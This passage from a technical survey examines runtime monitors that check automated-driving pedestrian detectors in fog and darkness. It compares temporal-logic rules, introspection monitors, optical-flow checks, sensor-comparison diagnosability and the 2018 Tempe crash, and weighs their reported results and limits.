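J = (I − A)/t + A

The filter estimates the fog brightness A from the 1,000 pixels that look most like pure fog, and the transmission t from the darkest colour values around each pixel. The small network sets how strongly the filter acts. In fog of brightness 200, the coat and wall measure 177 and 187, and a correct transmission of 0.17 restores them to about 60 and 120. The same correction amplifies noise of 2 brightness steps to about 12.

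Nobody told the network what a well-adjusted image looks like. Liu and colleagues trained it together with the detector, adding artificial fog or darkness to about two thirds of the images, so it learned whatever settings improved detection. These are their results in mean average precision, in percent:

| Test images | YOLO trained on clear images | YOLO trained on mixed images | IA-YOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
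| Artificial fog | 31.1 | 63.4 | 72.0 |
| Real fog | 28.8 | 30.8 | 37.1 |
| Artificial darkness | 45.9 | 52.3 | 59.4 |
| Real low light | 36.4 | 37.0 | 40.4 |

IA-YOLO gained 41 points over the detector trained on clear images in artificial fog, but only 8 in real fog. These figures are averages over several kinds of object, so they don't show the gain for pedestrians. Its filters added 13 milliseconds per image on a powerful graphics processor. *ERUP-YOLO* (2024) later used simpler filters with the same base detector and was more accurate than IA-YOLO and similar methods.

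Mixed training accounted for most of the improvement in artificial fog. In the dashcam comparison, Mallick and colleagues used a standard YOLO trained on an ordinary driving dataset, so IA-YOLO's steadier scores may come partly from its training and not only from its filters.

### Pedestrians who satisfy the rule by going undetected

The rule applies only after the detector has given someone a score of at least 0.3. If a pedestrian never reaches that score, the "if" part is false, so the rule holds and the monitor raises no alarm, however close she is to the car. It also raises no alarm if she has no box at all, because the formula then has no object to check.

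The invented scores from the earlier approach at 50 km/h show how serious this is. Treated as five successive frames, they give these robustness values:

| Approach | Scores | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.70, 0.82, 0.90, 0.94, 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Lower confidence | 0.52, 0.58, 0.66, 0.75, 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Late detection | 0.04, 0.11, 0.27, 0.41, 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Flicker | 0.56, 0.41, 0.62, 0.38, 0.83 | 0.13 |
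| Complete miss | 0.02, 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.17 | 0.13 |

All five robustness values are positive, so the monitor raises no alarm in any of the cases. The complete miss gets a higher value than the late detection, so a higher value does not always mean better detection.

The rule doesn't flag the flicker because it accepts any score above 0.25, while the car in this example ignores boxes that score below 0.5. Engineers could correct this by raising both of the rule's thresholds to 0.5, which would make the flicker a violation. The late detection and the complete miss would still satisfy the rule.

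This ambiguity also affects the dashcam results. Under the published formula, any value up to 0.30 can come from a person the detector hardly registered. Standard YOLO's 0.10 in the second night clip could mean that the pedestrian's score never fell below 0.35, or that it never rose above 0.20. Five of IA-YOLO's ten values are above 0.30, which is possible only if every tracked person's score stayed above 0.55. For the other five, someone would have to watch the clips to tell whether the scores were steadily high or steadily low.

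### Repairs and their costs

A monitor can flag people who appear too suddenly. Balakrishnan and colleagues require any object that scores above 0.8, and is not near the edge of the image, to have scored above 0.7 in the previous frame. A pedestrian who first appears in the middle of the image violates this rule, which suggests that the detector missed her before. The alarm comes too late to help detect her, but it could warn the car that detection has become unreliable and that it should slow down before it reaches the next pedestrian. The rule would also trigger when someone steps out from behind a van, and it would miss a late detection whose score climbs gradually.

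Later frames give better evidence that the detector missed a pedestrian in earlier ones. Once it finds her at 10 metres, software can trace her back through a recording and mark the images in which she went undetected. Engineers can use those images for training, but this happens too late to help the car brake. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, point out that finding a car ten frames after it pulls out of a driveway may be too late to prevent a collision.

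A monitor can use a map to check whether the detector finds signs and traffic lights at known positions. If the detector normally finds a certain sign at 60 metres but one night finds it only at 20, it may also be finding pedestrians late. This check would work before any pedestrian appears. It would require an accurate vehicle position and an up-to-date map, and it would not work on roads without mapped objects. A sign is also a poor substitute for a pedestrian at night because it reflects headlights far better than a dark coat does.

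A rule can also require a detection wherever another sensor measures an object of roughly human size, but that sensor must also work in fog or darkness.

Some newer monitors evaluate temporal rules without relying on the detector's list of objects. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate from camera images how well a rule is satisfied, then uses test data to calculate a statistical bound on the error. The bounds held at the promised rate on a pedestrian-crossing benchmark and on real driving data from Waymo. Such a monitor could respond to a pedestrian the detector has missed. But the model can fail in the same fog as the detector, and a bound calculated on clear days may not hold in fog.

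*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* applies temporal rules directly to a neural network's numerical summaries of images. Its experiments involved robots handling objects, so the method's value for driving is still unknown.

### Dependence on tracking

The rule refers to "the same person", so it relies on the tracker to link boxes correctly across frames. If the tracker mistakenly gives a pedestrian a new number, her old number disappears and the monitor raises a false alarm. If it attaches her number to a false detection on a nearby post, the rule is still satisfied even though the detector no longer detects her. Both mistakes are more likely in fog and darkness because the boxes are less reliable.

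In the night-time vehicle test, which had easier conditions, matching errors rather than the detector caused 2 of the 50 brief disappearances inspected and 6 of the 50 brief appearances.

Ramanagopal and colleagues tried to filter out such mistakes. They used a tracker to carry each car forward from earlier frames, and treated every tracked car without a matching detection as a possible miss. Flagging all of these gave an average precision of 0.65 to 0.87 on real street recordings, depending on the detector. They then trained a classifier on simulated scenes to classify each possible miss using features such as the missing box's position, size and overlap with other boxes. This raised the average precision to 0.87 to 0.94. The test covered only cars and scored only the gaps that the tracker proposed, so cars that the detector never found did not lower the scores.

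The length of a tolerable gap also depends on the tracker. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes an automated car approaching a stopped one. Its tracker drops an object after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. A monitor that reacts to every lost frame would be needlessly strict in this car. An alarm after 3 lost frames would ignore most flicker and still come 6 frames before the tracker dropped the object. Even a 3-frame delay could be too long if a pedestrian is already close.

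Persistence monitors can also miss errors that stay the same across frames. If the detector classifies a pedestrian as a post in every frame, or always places the bounding box a metre too far to the side, there is no change to flag. Fog is especially likely to cause such errors because it weakens the image in much the same way in each frame. Darkness may cause more flicker, which these monitors can detect, because photon noise differs in every exposure.

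### Checking detections against movement in the image

*A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2024) compares detections with optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the image has moved since the previous frame. As a car approaches a pedestrian, the movement inside the detection box around the pedestrian normally changes smoothly. A sudden change suggests that something has blocked the view or that the box is in the wrong place. In the study, such changes often coincided with missed detections.

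The method takes the median horizontal movement inside the box in the current frame and each of the previous five. It fits a straight line through these values and adds up the deviations from the line to get an error ε. It also measures Δd, the change in the length of the box's diagonal since the last frame, because a growing box takes in more moving pixels. The credibility score is

c-flow = sigmoid(Δd/ε)

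The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers normalise Δd and ε first so that the ratio can be negative and the score can fall below 0.5. A low score indicates a likely miss, and a high score indicates a credible detection.

When the detector loses a pedestrian, there is no box in which to measure movement, so the method estimates the pedestrian's position by extending the path of the earlier boxes and reuses the size of the last one. This requires at least two detections in the previous five frames.

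Lyssenko and colleagues tested the method on 142 pedestrian tracks from an automated-driving dataset. They grouped the results by time to collision, the time until the car would reach the pedestrian if neither changed course. For pedestrians less than two seconds away, the method flagged 88% of the misses and at most 1% of the correct detections at a threshold of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 94% to 100% of the misses and up to 2% of the correct detections. The scores separated misses from correct detections less clearly at longer times to collision, when a car has more room to brake.

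Those results used hand-drawn boxes for the missed pedestrians, which a moving car does not have. With estimated boxes, the method still found about 97% of the misses it had found with the hand-drawn ones. A false alarm rate of 2% is high for a monitor that checks every frame. At 10 frames per second, it would mean a false alarm about every five seconds for each nearby pedestrian, unless the monitor waited for several low scores in a row.

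The study did not test fog or darkness separately. Optical flow depends on visible edges and textures, so both would probably make it less accurate. In 35 images with low scores for correct detections, the researchers found 12 distant pedestrians with hardly any measurable movement, 9 partly hidden ones and 14 inaccurate boxes. Like the temporal logic rule, the method can't find a pedestrian the detector has never reported.

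### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road had street lighting. The vehicle was driving itself at about 72 km/h, and an operator was supposed to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US crash investigators, names the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It also documents how the software classified the pedestrian:

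| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
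| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman early enough for the car to stop. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and hard braking, a car at 72 km/h needs about 39 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.9 seconds at that speed. But whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to stop.

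The rule of Mallick and colleagues would not have raised an alarm, because it applies only to objects classified as pedestrians. A rule that required some object to remain near her position would probably not have raised one either. Hekmatnejad and colleagues, who use this crash as motivation, propose a more suitable rule, under which a new object must receive a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. The software violated this rule 5.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 100 metres away. A rule that tolerated two changes of class would still have raised an alarm about 3.8 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 70 metres away.

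The investigators do not report how often the software reclassified harmless objects, so the number of false alarms such a rule would cause is unknown. Uber was already worried about false alarms and had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second after detecting an emergency. An additional alarm would therefore have helped only if the car had acted on it.

A persistence monitor using only the camera would have had much less time. Kohli and Chadha (2018), in *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques*, ran four detectors on the dashcam video that Uber released. The earliest detection, by YOLO and another neural network, came less than a second before the impact. Before that, a monitor would have had no detections to check. NTSB investigators found that visibility at the site was considerably better than the car's video suggests, so a better camera might have allowed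 earlier detection.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version correctly classified the pedestrian at 88 metres and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact, which prevented the collision. The simulation tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the earlier positions.

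## Monitors that read the detector's internal signals

An introspection monitor reads signals from inside the detector's neural network while the car drives and predicts whether the detector is missing something in the current frame. Unlike a persistence monitor, it does not need an earlier detection of the pedestrian. In their review, Yatbaz and colleagues use "introspection" more broadly to mean any continuous check for perception errors, including checks on the raw image or the final boxes.

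The internal signals are mostly activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers respond to larger shapes such as bodies. The monitor is usually a second, much smaller network that uses these activations to estimate the probability that the detector has missed a pedestrian. It leaves the detector unchanged.

### What remains inside the detector after a miss

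Introspection can only work if a missed object leaves some trace in the network. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) looked for the step at which two detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, lose an object. Faster R-CNN proposes about 1,000 regions, adjusts and classifies each one, and then removes duplicate boxes. RetinaNet skips the proposals and classifies a dense grid of boxes.

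The researchers ran both on 7,363 photographs taken in low light, which show people, cars and ten other kinds of object. The detectors missed 28% and 30% of the objects:

| Why the detector missed the object | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate region covered it | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| The adjustment moved the box off it | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| The classifier rated it as background | 54.0% | 66.9% |
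| The classifier took it for another kind of object | 23.0% | 20.4% |
| A badly placed box displaced the correct one | 13.6% | 12.7% |

In more than half of the misses, Faster R-CNN had proposed the right region but then classified it as background. Miller and colleagues suggest that a monitor could look for regions that the proposal step scores highly but that produce no detection.

RetinaNet's result is weaker evidence of a trace because the detector considers about 163,000 boxes in a small image, so one of them will cover almost any object whether or not the network responded to it. The photographs also came from the internet, and people had been able to see and label every object counted. A pedestrian whose contrast is smaller than the image noise may leave a much weaker trace.

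### Confidence, uncertainty and predicted failure

A confidence score describes one reported box, while uncertainty describes how much the detector's answer varies when something about the detector changes. A monitor can measure uncertainty by running the same network several times with a random selection of its neurons switched off each time, or by running several separately trained networks. If five runs score the same box 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, the wide spread is a reason to distrust the box. But if all five runs miss a pedestrian, there are no scores to compare, so the monitor can't detect the miss this way.

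A predicted failure is the monitor's estimate, for the whole frame, of how likely it is that the detector has missed at least one object. This estimate can be high even when every reported box scores 0.95 or when the detector reports no boxes.

A low score on a reported box mainly indicates that the box may be wrong. Suppose the detector gives one pedestrian a score of 0.95, reports a litter bin as a person with a score of 0.3, and misses a second pedestrian. The bin would trigger a low-score alarm. Without the bin there would be no alarm, although the detector would still have missed the second pedestrian.

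In the TRIM experiment, the confidence baseline did worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues report that it caught 98% of the frames with a missed object, but only because it flagged nearly every frame, including 99% of those without one. Averaging the scores over four frames did not help.

A second model can be trained to extract some information about misses from the detector's scores. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained one such model on the scores alone. Its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random frame with a miss as riskier than a random frame without one, was 0.70 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On the more varied of their two driving datasets, it did slightly better than two monitors that used only the last layer of the detector's feature-extracting network. It may have learned that frames with many middling scores tend to be crowded, and that crowded frames tend to contain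 misses.

### Training a monitor on the detector's mistakes

To train their monitor for automated driving, for example, Keser and Knoll first train the detector on driving images and then freeze its weights. They run it on labelled images it has not seen, because a detector makes unusually few mistakes on its own training images. A program compares the detector's boxes with the labels and marks a frame as an error if any labelled object has no matching box. Earlier monitors instead learned to predict a frame's average precision, which can still be high when the detector misses one person but detects the other objects well.

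The monitor then learns to predict these marks from the activations. Frames with errors may be rare, so each one gets extra weight. If 900 frames are good and 100 contain a miss, each frame with a miss counts nine times as much as a good one. The researchers then test the monitor on a third set of images that were not used to train either network.

LFA, short for Layer Feature Attention, reads four layers of the detector and learns how much weight to give each. This table compares it with a monitor that reads only the last of them:

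| Dataset and detector | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, LFA | Error frames without an alarm, last layer | Error frames without an alarm, LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.89 | 0.91 | 6% | 21% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.79 | 0.84 | 20% | 20% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.77 | 0.80 | 33% | 13% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.70 | 0.72 | 4% | 3% |

LFA had the higher AUROC every time, but on KITTI with DETR it overlooked more than three times as many error frames at the chosen alarm threshold. The bottom row shows only 3% of error frames overlooked, but together with the F1 score that Keser and Knoll report, this implies that about 69% of the alarms were right and the rest were false. If two thirds of all frames contained a miss, random alarms would have been right almost as often.

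BDD100K includes night and rain scenes, which KITTI lacks, and *DriveDiTFit* (2024) also lists snow and fog among BDD100K's conditions. All the monitors did worse on BDD100K than on KITTI, which could mean that misses are harder to predict in varied weather and light. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, and Keser and Knoll did not separate their results by condition. An error in their results could also be a missed van rather than a missed pedestrian.

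LFA averages each layer's activations over the entire image before reading them, which is fast but removes nearly all the signal from any one pedestrian. In an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels, the last layer divides the scene into about 880 cells. A pedestrian 30 metres away, about 30 pixels tall and 10 wide, fills one or two of those cells and hardly changes the average. A monitor of this kind therefore probably learns which scenes are difficult rather than where the activations show signs of a person.

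### TRIM: lidar activations over several frames

TRIM applies introspection to a lidar detector for automated driving and adds a short memory of activations from recent frames. Occlusion and loss of echoes often develop gradually, so changes in the activations across frames could reveal a missed object that a single frame would not.

For each frame, TRIM reads up to three layers of the frozen detector. It reduces each channel (one grid of activations) in a layer to its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. Using all three layers gives 3,200 numbers per frame. A small network takes the numbers from four successive frames, covering 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability of a miss in the latest frame.

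A miss here means that some road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side has no detection of the right kind within 3 metres. The test included every detection that scored above 0.1, which is lenient because a car that ignores scores below 0.5 would miss some of the people the test counted as found.

Yatbaz and colleagues tested TRIM on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. The detector missed something in 918 of them. Reading four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. It also reduced false alarms from 82% to 76% of the frames without a miss, with the threshold set to catch 95% of the frames with one. The gain is real but small, and three repeated training runs do not show how much it would vary on other streets.

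The false alarms matter more than the gain. The last column below follows from the number of frames of each kind:

| Frames with a miss that trigger an alarm | Good frames that trigger an alarm | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

Random alarms would be correct 15% of the time. A car that slowed for every TRIM alarm at the 95% setting would drive slowly most of the time. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using TRIM's output only alongside other evidence.

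TRIM worked best with the first two of the three layers. An earlier comparison, *Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz et al., 2024), also found that early layers reveal lidar detection errors better than later ones. A pedestrian may return only a few lidar points, and later layers merge neighbouring cells.

The researchers also trained versions of the monitor to predict misses in future frames. The AUROC was 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds ahead, compared with 0.692 for the current frame. Such predictions could give a car time to slow down. But an object the detector is missing now will often still be undetected two seconds later, so the monitor may be recognising misses that have already begun.

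The experiment provides little evidence about fog or darkness. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) report in *nuScenes* that 19.4% of the labelled frames show rain and 11.6% were recorded at night. They chose routes in sun, rain and clouds, and do not list fog. The night frames hardly test TRIM, because lidar emits its own light. Yatbaz and colleagues give no separate results for rain.

### Comparing the detector with a general vision model

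The detector's activations alone may look normal when it misses a person. Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction therefore also uses DINO, a general vision model trained on unlabelled images. DINO summarises the whole image in 768 numbers that reflect the kind of scene, but it does not search for people.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained a network to convert DINO's summary and the activations of a YOLOv8 detector into two lists of 64 numbers each, a and b. The monitor compares them by cosine similarity:

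s = (a·b)/(|a|·|b|)

The value s is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. During training, the network learned to produce a high s for images in which the detector found everyone and a low s for images in which the detector missed someone. The monitor raises an alarm when s falls below 0.843.

In this study, a safety-critical miss is any labelled person with no matching box that scores at least 0.5. Missed cars and dogs do not count, so the target is closer to pedestrian safety than TRIM's. But a person far in the background counts as much as one directly in front of the camera. The training and test images are everyday photographs from the COCO collection, not footage from a vehicle's camera.

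The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of good images would trigger an alarm. The detector found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 test photographs. In the images the monitor accepted, it found 84.5%, compared with 69.1% in those accepted by the best competing monitor. The rate is higher because the monitor rejects images in which the detector missed many people, not because it finds more people. The detector still missed 15.5% of the people in the accepted images, so the absence of an alarm does not mean that the road is clear.

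The only test related to fog used images showing rain, snow or fog, with the threshold unchanged. The monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%, which reduced the share missed by about 16%, compared with 57% on ordinary photographs. The study does not separate fog from rain and snow, and it has no night test. Its conclusion gives a figure of 85% for new kinds of image too, but its results for six of them, from sketches to bad weather, average 34.2%.

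Running DINO alongside the detector takes considerable computing time, and Zimmermann and colleagues suggest checking only every few frames. DINO's input image is also only 518 pixels wide. If a car shrank its 1,280-pixel-wide camera image to that width, the pedestrian at 30 metres would be about 4 pixels wide.

### Body parts without a person

With an earlier monitor, engineers can inspect the reason for an alarm. Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, trained networks to find eight kinds of body part, such as heads, hands and lower legs. If the monitor finds a body part but no person box covers at least a fixed fraction of that part's box, the detector has probably missed someone.

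In one version, a separate network finds the parts. In another, the person detector itself learns to report both people and parts, so the monitor compares two outputs of the same network. The researchers also tried a second ordinary person detector for comparison. These are the results for the detector YOLOX on 11,691 everyday photographs:

| What the monitor compares with the person boxes | Images with a miss that it flagged | Share of alarms that were right |
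|---|---|---|
| A second person detector | 20% | 85% |
| A separate body-part detector | 40% | 85% |
| Body parts from the same network | 45% | 84% |

A separate network that looked for body parts found twice as many of the detector's failures as one that looked for whole people again. False alarms also roughly doubled, from 110 to 228, so the share of alarms that were correct stayed the same. Two networks trained on the same task tend to miss the same people, but a head above a parked car may be easy to find even when the rest of the body is hidden. The body-part monitor still failed to flag more than half of the images in which the detector missed someone.

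Schwaiger and colleagues did not test fog or darkness. Part detection could help on a dark road, where dipped headlights may light a pedestrian's legs and leave the upper body black. It is less suited to fog, which obscures every part of the body equally. Size is also a problem, because the smallest people in the training images covered 2,247 pixels. A pedestrian reaches that size in the 1,280-pixel camera only at about 11 metres, but a car at 50 km/h needs 21 metres to stop.

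### When fog has removed the person from the image

The detector calculates its activations from the image, so they cannot contain information about a pedestrian that the image lacks. In the earlier foggy-night example, the coat and the road differed by half a photon, and the noise was 21 photons. The network's activations, and the output of any monitor that reads them, would be practically the same whether or not the pedestrian was there. Such monitors can help when the image contains information about the pedestrian that the detector did not use.

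Fog weakens the detector's responses to edges across the whole image, and a monitor can learn that misses are common in such frames. But it learns this only if its training data mark those misses, and foggy images are hard to label. In nuScenes, annotators labelled an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. If engineers applied the same rule to drives in dense fog, a pedestrian hidden from both sensors would have no label. The frame would count as having no misses, and the monitor would learn not to raise an alarm in the worst conditions. Training with artificial fog avoids this problem if the artificial fog resembles real fog.

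The monitor is also a trained network, so it can fail on unfamiliar images for the same reasons as the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues partly answer this concern by pointing out that two random lists of 64 numbers are nearly perpendicular, with a similarity typically within about 0.125 of zero. If an unfamiliar image made the two networks produce unrelated outputs, the similarity would almost certainly fall below 0.843 and trigger an alarm. Real fog, however, shifts a network's output rather than randomizing it, and the modest result on bad-weather images suggests that the shift is often too small or in the wrong direction to trigger an alarm.

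### Recognising trouble without finding the person

Defenders of introspection can reply that the monitor only has to recognise when the detector is unreliable, so that the car slows down. This is easier than finding the pedestrian, and it remains possible when the pedestrian is not visible in the image.

A monitor that recognises only fog or darkness is a condition monitor with a more complicated input, and overall scores can hide this. Suppose half of the test frames come from daytime, when the detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and half from night, when it misses one in 60%. A monitor that only distinguished night from day would reach an AUROC of about 0.77, higher than TRIM's, although it could not tell a safe night frame from a dangerous one. To find out whether introspection adds anything, researchers would have to test it on foggy frames alone and on night frames alone.

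In *Pixel Invisibility*, Wang and Wijesekera (2020) describe a monitor that marks the parts of a colour image in which objects may be invisible. They first trained a thermal-camera network on daytime scenes to produce the same activations as a colour detector. In the dark, the two networks' activations diverge because the colour camera loses information that the thermal camera keeps. They then trained a third network to predict the size of this difference from the colour image alone, so the car needs no thermal camera on the road. Nobody has to label the invisible objects for training.

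In night scenes, the monitor marked 35.9% of the image area and covered 77.5% of the area of objects that a standard detector had missed. Marking the same amount of area at random would have covered only 35.9%. At dusk, the monitor marked 22.2% of the image and covered 73.4%. The test images contained 7,821 cars but only 626 people, so these figures mostly reflect missed vehicles. Wang and Wijesekera also recorded 500 image pairs in fog, but their coverage figures are for dawn, dusk and night.

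A map of this kind is more useful to the car than an alarm for the whole frame, because the car has reason to slow down for a marked area on its planned path, even if nobody is there, but does not need to brake for a dark field beside the road. On an unlit road, much of the path beyond the reach of the headlights would probably be marked all the time, so the car would have to be able to stop within the unmarked part.

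## Monitors that compare sensors or detectors

A comparison monitor takes two sources that cover the same space, such as a camera and a lidar, and treats disagreement between them as evidence that one has failed. It can therefore use information about a pedestrian who is missing from the camera image, which a monitor limited to the camera detector's internal signals cannot. For example, if the camera detector reports an empty crossing and the lidar detector reports a person on it, the monitor can flag the disagreement. It cannot detect the error if both detectors miss the person.

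### From two object lists to an alarm

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a monitor built for Apollo, Baidu's open-source software for driverless cars. The monitor compares the objects reported by the camera, the lidar, the radar and the software that merges all three.

Before a monitor can compare the lists, they must describe the same moment and use the same coordinates. The car keeps moving between measurements, so an image and a slightly older lidar scan place the same standing pedestrian at different distances. Antonante and colleagues pair the lists that are closest in time. Converting positions to shared coordinates requires knowing exactly how each sensor is mounted, because a one-degree error in a sensor's angle misplaces a pedestrian at 30 metres by half a metre.

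The monitor then keeps only the objects in the area that both sensors cover. Otherwise, when comparing a lidar that scans in all directions with a forward-facing camera, it would report a mismatch for everyone behind the car. Fog makes this area hard to define because it shortens each sensor's range by a different amount. If the monitor uses clear-air ranges, it raises an alarm about every distant object that only one sensor can still detect. Shrinking the area stops those alarms, but the monitor then no longer checks for pedestrians further away.

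The first check compares the number of objects in the two lists. The second pairs each object with its closest counterpart and fails if any pair is at least 2.5 metres apart. The third compares the classes of the paired objects. If the camera misses a pedestrian on the left and reports a non-existent one on the right, both lists contain one person, so the first check passes. The second check catches this error unless the false detection is close to the real pedestrian.

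The monitor needs a rule for which source to use when they disagree. The car could treat every reported object as real, but it would then brake for every sensor's false detections. Another option is a fixed ranking of the sensors. Antonante and colleagues tested one that ranked radar as the most reliable and the camera as the least, and it identified faulty components about as accurately as their best trained method. Such a ranking is risky for pedestrian detection because radar measures people poorly.

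### How many faults the checks can identify

Detecting a fault is easier than identifying which source is wrong. Diagnosability theory gives a way to calculate how many faults a given set of checks can identify. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) adapted the theory from multiprocessor computers to perception systems.

A system is κ-diagnosable if the results of its checks always identify every faulty source, provided that no more than κ are faulty. Antonante and colleagues assume that a check comparing two sources always fails if exactly one of them is wrong, and may pass or fail if both are. With N sources that can each fail in one way, one condition is

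κ ≤ (N − 1)/2

Identifying κ simultaneous faults also requires that each source take part in at least κ checks and that the checks link the sources closely enough. Two sources are too few to identify any fault, three can be enough to identify one, and identifying two simultaneous faults takes at least five.

Suppose the camera reports nobody on a crossing and the lidar reports a person. Either the camera has missed her or the lidar has made a false detection, and the comparison looks the same in both cases. Adding a radar gives three comparisons:

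| What happened | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the camera misses her | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Only the lidar misses her | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Nobody is there, but the radar reports someone | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Camera and lidar both miss her | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| All three miss her | Agree | Agree | Agree |

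The first three rows differ, so the monitor can identify any single fault. The third and fourth rows are identical, so a majority vote would classify the radar as faulty in both, even though only the radar has detected the pedestrian in the fourth. We should expect the fourth case in fog, which weakens the camera and the lidar but hardly affects the radar.

Under the assumption above, the complete Apollo monitor, with 18 checks, is guaranteed to identify up to three simultaneous faults. If a check can pass even when only one source is wrong, the monitor is not guaranteed to identify any.

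Antonante and colleagues tested the monitor in a driving simulator, in ten kinds of scene that included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck. They varied the time of day and added rain and fog. A simple rule raised an alarm whenever any check failed, and it was right about whether there was a fault in 89% of the test samples. Identifying individual faults was harder. The best-balanced method found 67% of them, and 85% of the faults it named were real. They did not break down the results by weather or light.

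In another scene, a deer crossed the road in front of a car travelling at 30 km/h. The radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds of braking to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view. The camera and the lidar both missed it, so their outputs matched and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. A monitor that stored the earlier detection could have kept the alarm on. In ten repeats in different light and weather, the first alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, and there were no false alarms.

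### Two predictions from one camera

The two sources can also be two programs that analyse the same image. In *Online Collision Risk Estimation via Monocular Depth-Aware Object Detectors and Fuzzy Inference*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2024) compare the output of an automated car's object detector with a depth map, which is a second network's estimate of the distance at every pixel. Sudden jumps in depth outline nearby objects of any kind. In one recorded drive, the detector kept missing a person in a wheelchair who was visible in the depth map.

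The method pairs each object from the depth map with the closest detection and measures how well they align. One measure is the overlap of the two boxes. The other is the relative difference in distance:

(distance from the detector − distance from the depth map)/(distance from the depth map)

If the depth map places a person at 15 metres and the detector places her at 18, the relative difference is 0.2. An object without a matching detection gets the worst values, an overlap of 0 and a relative difference of 1. The software averages each measure over all objects in the frame and converts the averages into a risk between 0 and 1.

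The conversion uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can be partly "medium" and partly "high". Its rules combine these terms, for example to assign a high risk when the detector places objects much too far away. Liao and colleagues wrote one set of rules by hand, but rules learned from labelled drives predicted the detector's safety-related errors better. Averaging is a weakness for pedestrian safety because one missed person among several well-aligned cars may hardly raise the estimated risk.

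The researchers tested the method on 110 recorded street scenes, concentrating on objects within 20 metres. This table gives the results for four of the six conditions, with all kinds of object combined:

| Scenes | Correct detections that the depth map confirmed | Missed objects that the depth map found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 881 of 1,180 (75%) | 382 of 1,279 (30%) |
| Artificial rain | 402 of 614 (65%) | 376 of 922 (41%) |
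| Artificial snow | 129 of 361 (36%) | 423 of 1,211 (35%) |
| Night | 148 of 795 (19%) | 149 of 495 (30%) |

At night, the depth map failed to confirm four out of five correct detections, so a missing confirmation was almost no help in judging whether a detection was right. It still found 30% of the objects that the detector had missed. None of the recorded scenes included fog.

Liao and colleagues also connected the monitor to a simulated self-parking car, which slowed down whenever the risk exceeded 0.5. The car avoided more than 80% of collisions, but they do not report how often it slowed down unnecessarily. A car that is parking also has far more time to stop than one on a road.

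### Checking only whether something is in the way

A car can avoid an obstacle without identifying it. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a separate lidar check that detects solid objects in the car's way without classifying them. If the main detector has missed an obstacle that the car could hit, the check overrides the driving software and brakes. Because the check does not classify objects, it cannot lose track of a pedestrian by reclassifying her, as the car's software did in the Tempe crash.

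The check uses geometry instead of a neural network. It goes through the lidar points in each vertical column from bottom to top. On a flat road, the line between neighbouring points is nearly level, but it rises steeply where the beams hit a person. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the check reports an obstacle. Because the calculation is simple, engineers can prove which obstacles the check will detect at a given distance, and derive a speed at which the car can always stop in time.

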